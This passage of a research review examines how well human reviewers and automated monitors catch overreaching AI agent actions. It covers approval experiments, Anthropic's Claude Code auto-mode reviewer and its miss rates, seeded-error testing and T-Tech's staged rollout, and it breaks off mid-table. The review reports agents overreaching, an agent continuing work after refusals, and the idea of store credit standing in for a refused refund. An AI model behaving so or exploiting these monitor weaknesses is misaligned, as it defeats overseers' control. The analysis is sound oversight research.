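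The people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94% of the necessary actions through. The group with the model blocked 53.9% of the overreach, and the group with standing rules blocked 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, deciding on every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than the rules did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the model group and the rules group is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

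The rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two times out of three. They had ruled out 56 such actions in a questionnaire before the task, but later approved 24 of them. For private data, a rule of "never" would have blocked all the overreach without interfering with the assigned tasks, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

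Yan can't explain why people in the rules group approved more. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already taken care of safety. The design also has a weakness, because 19 of the 35 people in that group joined after the random assignment had ended. Excluding those 19 makes the gap slightly larger, at 25 points.

The group with the model is the most relevant to teams that plan to combine automated and human review. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, along with three necessary ones. The participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, yet they approved 46% of the overreaching actions it asked about. If an automated reviewer only refers doubtful actions to a person, many of the overreaching actions it flags can therefore still be approved.

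Approving overreach in this experiment is not always a mistake. Someone may want a $12 insurance policy they didn't ask for, and 88% of the participants who decided on every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the overreach. The experiment measures what people will accept as much as what they notice. A reviewer at the shop has less discretion, because a refund that breaks the shop's policy is wrong even if the reviewer finds it reasonable.

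Participants in all three groups said they felt in control. If an organization asks its reviewers whether the approval process works, they will probably say it does, regardless of how many harmful proposals they catch.

### How much depends on bad proposals being rare

People stopped about 60% of the overreach in Yan's simulated day and 14% of the dangerous commands in the coding sessions. How often harmful proposals came up may be one reason for the difference. In the simulated day, seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants met the first within minutes and had reason to expect more. In the coding sessions, only one request was dangerous, and it sometimes came after more than 50 harmless ones.

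Older laboratory research suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images of cluttered objects, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed a much larger share of the targets when 1% of the images contained one than when 50% did. When people rarely find anything, they seem to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

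Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is consistent with these findings. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices show this bias, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably remove it. A reviewer who has seen an agent be right 99 times has good reason to expect the hundredth proposal to be right too. This expectation is hard to train away because it is usually correct.

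But rarity alone doesn't explain all the results. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of all proposals were malicious, yet participants who saw a conventional approval prompt stopped only 45% of the malicious ones. That is worse than in Yan's experiment, where bad proposals were less common. The coding testers' early detection rate was also only about 17%, even though someone on their fifth prompt has had little time to learn that danger is rare.

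The experiments differ in other ways that could matter as much. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, while the testers' job was to write code, which the prompts interrupted. "Read your private messages" is also easier to judge than a line of shell code. The malicious proposals in Hossain and colleagues' experiment often looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what had happened several steps earlier. To isolate the effect of rarity, an experiment would have to show the same proposals to similar people and vary only how many were bad. Hossain and colleagues recommend this, and expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

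If detection falls as the number of requests rises, asking a person about every action could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulated reviewer that made no mistakes in its first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions.

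The result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and he says no study has yet measured one in real people. The decline among the coding testers supports the curve's direction but not its starting point, since even fresh testers were far from perfect. If people miss most dangerous proposals from the start, saving their attention helps less than the simulation suggests.

The shop's conditions fall between those of the two main experiments. If four of its 200 daily proposals are wrong, errors are about as rare as they were for the coding testers. But its reviewer reads plain descriptions of refunds and has no other task, which is closer to Yan's setting. The reviewer would stop two or three of the day's four errors at a detection rate of 60%, but only about one every two days at 14%. The shop can't determine from the published experiments which of these rates to expect.

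### What the reviewer needs to see

The shop has some control over the preview, and several experiments have tested whether a better one helps. Hossain and colleagues studied actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file's name is unremarkable, so a reviewer can't see the problem from the request alone.

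Researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20, each with a different approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on malicious proposals and six on harmless ones.

| What the screen showed | Malicious proposals stopped | Harmless proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
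| The description and the exact tool arguments | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of every step, in time order | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, arranged around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen, which the paper proposes, quotes the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact action waiting for approval. It also states the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps in one place: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the agent would now send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded steps behind this statement. The software builds the statement from its own record of what the agent did, never from the agent's account, and leaves the judgment to the reviewer.

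Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing information. Arranging it better added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but plausible values range from almost 20 points better to about four points worse. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, the group using the log and the group using the new screen each approved seven of 30 malicious proposals. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to convey such a chain of steps.

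The shop would need just under an hour of staff time to review two hundred decisions at 16 seconds each, and almost two hours at 33 seconds each. The refund record described earlier has much of what helped here, including the exact arguments and the customer's other refunds, but it lacks the customer's own words. If it quoted the customer's request for a new blender, the reviewer could notice that the agent is proposing a refund instead.

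A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants mostly checked finished work rather than approving proposals, but both tasks require looking for errors.

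In the first study, people used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. People's reasons for accepting wrong answers are more informative. They often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows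 a sensible plan clearly but hides the one step that went wrong.

The final study built the checklist into the full display and compared it with the ordinary one. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the old one. When they found an error, it took them an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks raised people's confidence. The researchers had written the checklists from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark.

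The "reason" field in the shop's refund record carries the same risk, because a reviewer may judge whether the argument makes sense without opening the customer's photo. Placing the photo beside the reason would at least make the reason easier to check.

The remaining study with human supervisors, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used shopping and social media websites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, doing eight others. Participants could pause the recording, let it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

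With supervision, people avoided the trick more often on ten of the 16 tasks, equally often on four and less often on two. The paper's text reports an improvement on 14 tasks, which seems to include the four ties. The share of people who avoided the ticked box rose from 33% to 80%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a rate by roughly nine percentage points.

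Some of this success was due to the agent. When Operator worked alone in an earlier phase, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With people supervising, avoidance was above 90% on each of the 11 but ranged from 25% to 82% on the other five. The pause seemed to help, since people did better on four of those five than they did unaided, but it didn't make them reliable.

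Supervisors also noticed less manipulation, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent picked, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. A shop reviewer who sees a preview of a $40 refund has the same problem, because the preview draws attention to whether $40 is the right amount and away from whether the customer wanted money at all.

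### How Anthropic's automated reviewer decides

The automated reviewer that outperformed the testers is a language model, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Most actions never reach it because ordinary rules allow those that can't change the system, such as searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect and reverse later. The model reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

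The model first answers in one word whether to block the action, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the action goes ahead. If it answers yes, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. Only a small share of actions therefore go through the slow, compute-heavy reasoning.

Its instructions include more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying data or sending it outside the company, and a short list of exceptions. The model must also check whether the user authorised the particular action, because serving the user's goal isn't enough. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the code) does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

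The reviewer model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' output. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve a command. In tests, adding the explanations and tool output made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. A similar restriction, at least for a first look, might have helped the human reviewers who accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

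When the automated reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the system stops and asks a person.

In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions from employees' work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. Without the second look, it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions but missed only 6.6% of the overreach. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid most of the unnecessary blocks. The shop could choose differently for account deletions, since there is only about one a day and an unnecessary block wastes a few minutes.

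With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also has a bias that is hard to avoid, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and so omits overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A model in the shop would make the same mistake if it correctly identified a deletion as permanent but treated "I'm done with your newsletters" as a request to close the account.

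The miss rate depends heavily on the test. In the August experiment, which used clearly dangerous commands, it was 11%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer against artificial attacks, and the share the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't describe real traffic. None of these figures would apply to the shop, whose typical errors are wrong amounts and misread requests.

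*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark much closer to the shop, simulated the back office of an online retailer. Smaller models worked through refunds, product recalls and stock corrections, and a supervising model saw each irreversible action before it ran. The supervisor could replace one action per run. To score the replacement, the researchers restored the exact state before that step, ran the new action and let the original agent continue, five times in all. They then subtracted the success rate of five runs with the original action, so that the supervisor got no credit for luck.

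The researchers also had models diagnose failed runs afterwards, but skill at this was a poor guide to live performance. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at finding the decisive mistake after the fact but the weakest of five live supervisors. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 percentage points lower live than in hindsight. One of the two best live supervisors was a small open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A model diagnosing a failed run is told that something went wrong, whereas a live supervisor must also detect this, without stopping runs that would have succeeded. A team that chooses its automated reviewer by asking models to explain past mistakes could therefore choose the wrong one.

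In the live test, 62 of the 87 runs failed, so bad cases were even more common than in the experiments with people. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model stays as accurate when only one run in 50 fails, even though a model may not get tired.

### What the experiments leave for human reviewers

The testers' results show how people treat prompts that interrupt other work, so the gap between 89% and 13.6% may not apply to an attentive reviewer with the right evidence and enough time. In the experiment with the consequence-based screen, untrained volunteers stopped three in four malicious proposals, though half of all proposals were malicious and they had only 12 to judge.

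Anthropic likewise says that its automated reviewer is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that using it to replace careful manual approval of every action is arguably a step backwards. When Anthropic made automated review the default five months later, it still advised users to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice deserves attention because a company has little commercial reason to point out its own product's limits.

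Human reviewers can also use information beyond what they are shown. An automated reviewer has to decide from the inputs its designers chose, while a person at the shop can phone the customer, ask the warehouse about a batch of cracked jugs, or remember that the same story came in last week. Few of the experiments test this ability. Yan's participants and the volunteers with the four approval screens could only allow or refuse what they were shown. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people could use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves to check the agent's answer. Experiments without that freedom may underestimate what reviewers could contribute in a real workplace, though reviewers there may not have time to investigate.

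The shop's rarest action is account deletion, which happens only once a day, so a reviewer could spend ten minutes on it without getting tired. Refunds and emails arrive by the dozen, so an automated reviewer can review them before a person does.

Hossain and colleagues propose a slightly different division of the work, based on certainty. Their monitoring program tracks which data went into which file and compares each proposed action with the user's restrictions. It can return "unknown" when the record is incomplete. In a test with two small open-weight models, blocking every action the monitor flagged or couldn't resolve reduced the number of malicious runs in which harm occurred from 52 of 120 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

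When part of the record was missing, the same caution blocked so much harmless work that the agent finished only about 77% of it. The paper suggests sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing, instead of blocking them. That seems sensible, but nobody has tested it, and Yan's participants approved almost half of the overreach that a model referred to them. The shop would do better to let clear refusals from its automated reviewer stand unless a second person overturns them with a written reason.

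### Measuring a team's own detection rate

Published detection rates range from 14% to 76%, so the shop needs to measure its own. It can do this with seeded errors, which are known bad proposals that a team places among the real ones and that cannot be carried out. The share that reviewers stop estimates their detection rate. Airports test luggage screeners this way, using X-ray machines that sometimes add the image of a weapon to a harmless bag. Anthropic's experiment used the same method, with one seeded error per tester.

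For the shop, a seeded error might be a $400 refund where the policy allows $40, a refund for a customer who asked for a replacement, or the deletion of an account whose owner only wanted fewer emails. The best source is the agent's own past mistakes, with the details changed, because invented errors tend to be too obvious. The coding testers had a fair chance of catching the harmful commands, which were clearly dangerous, and reviewers might catch a subtle refund error even less often.

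The seeded proposals also have to resemble what reaches the reviewer. If an automated check already rejects every refund above the order total, the shop's staff never see such refunds, so seeding them doesn't test the staff. The testers stopped 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only about 5% of those that the automated reviewer had let through. The second figure is the relevant one when a person reviews only what an automated check has passed.

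A seeded error looks real on screen, so the payment system has to block it if the reviewer approves it. Each seed should carry a request number that the payment system always refuses, and the label marking it as a test should be stored in the harness, where the reviewer can't see it. As soon as the reviewer decides, the system should reveal that the case was a test, so that nobody calls a customer about a refund that never existed. Seeded cases should not count toward the acceptance rate or the number of clean runs.

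How often to seed bad proposals is a compromise between speed and realism. Seeding 20 in one afternoon would give a quick answer, but it would also make errors unusually common, which might make the reviewer more alert than usual. Seeding one a day among 200 real cases hardly changes the reviewer's experience, but collecting 20 takes four working weeks. If reviewers stop 12 of those 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. With 60 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%. Spreading the seeds between early and late in a shift would show whether detection declines as it did among the coding testers, although comparing the two halves takes more seeds.

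Reviewers should know that the shop seeds errors, even if they don't know which cases contain them. This may make them a little more vigilant, which is fine as long as the seeding continues. If reviewers catch 60% of the seeded errors during a trial and the shop then stops seeding, the catch rate may drop without anyone noticing.

The estimate also lets the shop work out roughly how many errors its reviewers miss. If they catch 60% of seeded errors and stop six real ones in a week, then about ten bad proposals probably arrived, and four got through and now look like clean runs. This assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones; if they are easier, more than four got through.

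The shop should also record how many correct proposals its reviewers refuse. In the experiment with four screens, each time reviewers stopped more malicious proposals, they also approved slightly fewer harmless ones, with approvals falling from 91.7% to 85.8% overall. At 200 cases a day, a drop of that size would leave about a dozen more customers waiting for money the shop owes them.

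## How people approve agent actions in everyday use

Records of everyday use include many figures for how often people approve agent actions, but hardly any for how often they catch problems. Much of the public data covers coding agents, especially Claude Code.

### Approved prompts and prompts that never appear

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. The company doesn't explain the difference, and the two figures may cover different users, so they don't establish a rise. Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex, but it also says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully people review, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

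When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. Part of the gap may exist because a plan covers many steps. If users refused each request independently with a probability of 3%, a task with 16 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. Rejecting a plan can also mean that the user prefers another approach. The higher rate therefore shows that people are willing to refuse a plan, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous step in one.

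Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. A narrow rule might cover only a code formatter. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

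The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still see, and it gives the most weight to people who haven't changed their settings, because they see the most prompts. If a reviewer at the shop set a rule to approve every refund under $50, those refunds would also drop out of the acceptance rate, even though the agent would still be paying them without review.

Products also differ in which actions they require users to approve. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. With a tool set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes treated the user's request as implied permission and created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked every time and did not allow approval in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings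 for that browser and opened Gmail without a prompt. The same task could therefore require several approvals in one product and none in another, which makes acceptance rates hard to compare across products.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely inspect or adjust. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at least has a visible switch for automated review, but the switch applies to every tool in the session. Research prototypes offer more options, but only six of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

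Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the automated reviewer in Cursor, a code editor, blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The agent can often find another way without involving the user, and only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. Claude Code's users refuse a similar share of requests, 3%, but users and an automated reviewer can have similar refusal rates while making very different decisions.

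### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The automated reviewer launched on 24 March, after the study, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), so auto-approval here generally meant that neither a person nor a model checked each action before it ran.

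Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. It therefore advises against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

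This interpretation is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for it than it looks. People who see every command can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but once they have approved everything in advance, they can only interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, so people may not be checking any more than before.

Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Preventing harm is not among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

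Anthropic itself offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Newcomers start with manual approval because it is the default setting, whatever they think of the agent. The study's figures on experience also include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user had to open about five sessions a day to reach 750 before the study appeared. The figures for beginners include everyone, but those for the most experienced include only these heavy users, who may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.

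In *AI Agent Autonomy*, a vendor's analysis of another set of Claude Code records, jellyfishresearch classed human involvement as low in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, but in only 9% of turns outside the longest tenth. This doesn't necessarily mean that people step back from long tasks, because the analysis starts a new turn whenever the person steps in, so a turn can only become long if the person leaves the agent alone. The data also don't distinguish interruptions from users adding information.

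Watching an agent instead of approving each action works best when mistakes are easy to undo. A developer who notices a bad edit a minute later can usually restore the old version of the file. In a sample of almost a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface for developers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example. The shop's agent emails a customer in nearly every case, and the shop can't recall those emails, so habits that suit programmers could let most of the agent's mistakes reach customers before anyone reacts.

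In the same sample, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. The most complex tasks get the least supervision, though people may have good reasons to leave a long task alone, since approving hundreds of steps is impractical.

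### Trust, fatigue or a different way of checking

Logs record what people clicked but not why. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people for their reasons. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Many respondents described trusting agents in sensible ways. About 77% said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do the same when a request is unexpected. About 82% are more willing to grant permission when the agent works in an isolated environment, and about 32% watch less closely once an agent has performed reliably. If people really behave this way, a high acceptance rate partly reflects trust that the agent has earned.

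But the same people also described fatigue and haste, and approvals given for those reasons would not reflect a judgement about the agent. Only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a fast tool. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing and just test the result.

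Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Michael and Roesner found two proposals that update an agent's permissions from the user's decisions and give the user no way to prevent or reverse the update. With such a system, approvals that a reviewer gave while tired could become the shop's policy.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found no evidence that those who gave agents more autonomy made up for less careful approval with other safeguards. It compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more autonomy went with less careful approval. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards showed a significant link.

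Overall, 64% of the developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not reliably more careful about its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A shop reviewer might similarly polish the wording of every email but pay little attention to the attached refund.

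Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. People who use agents a lot may both hear about more problems and answer more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. That fits the experiments in which reviewers did better when they could see an action's exact contents, although careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect code changes and to review actions closely.

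Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. Approving a harmless command without close review can also be reasonable. The percentages are therefore rough, but they do show that trust and fatigue coexist, often in the same person, and that one can't distinguish them using a log of approvals.

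There is better evidence that people check results after the work is done. *SWE-chat* (2026) examined coding sessions with real users and reports that they corrected or objected to the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts. Many developers also prefer fewer, better-timed questions. In a small survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent consults the user, 11 of 21 experienced users wanted check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. For the shop, the natural milestone is just before the agent sends, pays or deletes.

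### Harm in sessions that Anthropic flagged

Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions by harm rather than only counting approvals. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage about as severe as deleting rows from a live database.

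Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested.

These figures come from real work, so they complement the experiment with paid testers, but nobody assigned users to a mode at random. The automated reviewer was still a preview at the time (Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July), so early adopters may have been more skilled or had better-protected systems. Developers working on production databases may also have kept manual approval because they had more to lose, as Anthropic advised. Either difference could produce more serious harm under manual approval even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

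A second problem is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones. Serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions ($0.01 \times 0.063$) and 0.072% of all automated ones ($0.03 \times 0.024$), so the automated rate would be higher, although it is lower among flagged sessions. These flagging rates are invented. Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones or the number of sessions it graded.

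It is also unclear how much people reviewed in the manual sessions. Half of the command-line users ran some shell commands under standing rules, so a harmful command could have run in manual mode without a prompt. The comparison would then reflect weak rules as well as people's inattention. A fairer test would assign accounts to a mode at random, leave their rules in place and count harm across all sessions. Without such a test, the flagged sessions are consistent with automated review preventing more harm than typical manual approval, but we can't tell from them how much more.

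### What an acceptance rate can show

Suppose four of the day's 200 proposals are wrong, and the shop's reviewer approves 194 and refuses six. A careful reviewer might stop all four bad proposals and refuse two good ones. A careless one might refuse six good proposals and let all four bad ones through. Both have an acceptance rate of 97%, but the careful reviewer's detection rate is 100% and the careless reviewer's is zero.

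In general, if $a$ is the acceptance rate, $b$ the share of proposals that are bad, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the share of good proposals that the reviewer refuses, then

$$1 - a = bd + (1 - b)f$$

A high approval rate $a$ can mean that the agent is reliable (small $b$) or that the reviewer is inattentive (small $d$). Collecting more approvals makes the estimate of $a$ more precise but doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

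The equation still limits the detection rate to at most $(1 - a)/b$, because $f$ can't be negative. If a later audit finds that 20 of the 200 proposals were bad, a reviewer who refused only six stopped at most 30% of the bad ones. Once the shop has an independent estimate of how many proposals are bad, it can therefore use the acceptance rate to detect poor reviewing, but not to prove good reviewing, because all six refusals may have been mistakes.

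An overall acceptance rate also hides changes in how reviewers handle rare actions. The shop's agent proposes about one deletion a day, so a reviewer who went from refusing every deletion to approving them all would raise the rate by only half a percentage point. The shop needs separate figures for emails, refunds and deletions, along with the time each decision took and the reason for each refusal. A median of two seconds per refund decision would suggest that reviewers aren't opening customers' photos.

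People need to follow up on refusals too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the work. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals. If a $40 refund is refused, the shop's agent might offer the customer $40 in store credit instead. The record would show a successful refusal, even though the customer still received $40 in value.

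A change in the acceptance rate can still be a warning. If acceptance of refunds falls from 97% to 90% in the week after the shop rewrites the agent's instructions, someone should look at the refused cases, even though the cause may be a stricter reviewer. A rise is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped checking. If the shop moved refunds to the next stage of the rollout after a month above 97%, the agent would qualify most easily with a reviewer who approved everything.

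## What staged rollouts have measured

Acceptance rates are weak evidence by themselves, but the technology company T-Tech built a rollout around them and also measured the results in other ways. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech's customer-support agent came to handle 45% of sessions without an operator. The setting resembles the shop's, because operators chat with customers and use the same software for account checks, data updates and credit requests. The system's developers wrote the paper, and outsiders can't check the private data behind it.

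### Four stages at T-Tech

Before the agent took any action, T-Tech's software recorded what operators saw on their screens and what they clicked, typed and sent, typically for a week or at least one full business cycle. The team then trained a small language model on these records to predict an operator's next action from the recent chat and the state of the screen.

In the suggestion stage, the model worked on live cases alongside an operator. It could take steps that don't affect the customer, such as opening a screen, without approval, but it needed approval for critical actions, such as sending a message or ending the session. The operator either accepted the proposed action or did something else and later returned control to the model.

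T-Tech used the accepted and rejected proposals to train a second model, called a critic, to estimate how likely an operator is to accept an action. In the next stage, a critical action goes ahead without an operator's review if the critic scores it above a threshold. Otherwise the operator decides, and the agent continues from wherever the operator leaves the case. This lets one operator supervise several sessions at once. A person still confirms the end of every session and can repair earlier mistakes before closing it.

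In the last stage, the agent can handle a session from start to finish without that confirmation. T-Tech can keep the confirmation longer if the agent doesn't yet end sessions reliably. A new procedure takes about two weeks to reach partial automation.

### How T-Tech sets the threshold

T-Tech chooses the threshold so that operators would accept a target share, such as 90%, of the critical actions the critic passes. Suppose the critic scores 1,000 past proposals that operators have already accepted or rejected. With a threshold of 0.5, it passes 800 proposals, and operators had accepted 640 of those, or 80%. With a threshold of 0.8, it passes 500, and operators had accepted 450 of those, or 90%. The team would choose 0.8 and leave the other 500 decisions to people.

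T-Tech estimates the share of proposals operators would accept, using stored proposals that the critic did not see in training. It refines this estimate while people still confirm the end of each session, and also tracks how often they refuse to close a session and how often they have to correct something before closing it.

A 90% target allows more errors than it seems to. If a session contains three critical actions and each has an independent 90% chance of being acceptable, all three are acceptable only 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). If the shop's agent proposes 50 refunds a day, the same target would allow five payments a day that a reviewer would have refused. That error rate may be tolerable for opening the wrong procedure, which an operator can fix in seconds, but not for paying out money.

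Because the critic learns from approvals, it also learns the mistakes of tired operators, and the estimated acceptance share stays high. Training a separate critic helped only modestly. In an offline test, its precision (roughly, how often its verdicts matched the operators') was 74.7%, compared with 70.8% when the team used the first model's own confidence as the score.

Corrections from operators improved the agent too. When the team added 40,000 corrected examples to 170,000 logged ones, the model's accuracy on cases like the ones operators had rejected rose from 14.9% to 25.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary cases. The model still failed to match the operator's correction in about three out of four of these difficult cases, so the system depends on recognising them and handing them to a person.

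### What operators accepted and rejected

Over one week, operators accepted 91.7% of proposals to transfer a chat to a colleague, 86.7% of proposed clicks and 84.8% of proposals to close a chat. They accepted only 50.8% of proposed messages, where tone and wording matter and many phrasings can be acceptable.

To find out why operators said no, the team sorted 9,370 rejections from four days into seven groups and examined 100 from each. It then estimated the reasons for the whole set:

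| Reason for the rejection | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| The model made a mistake | 43.2% |
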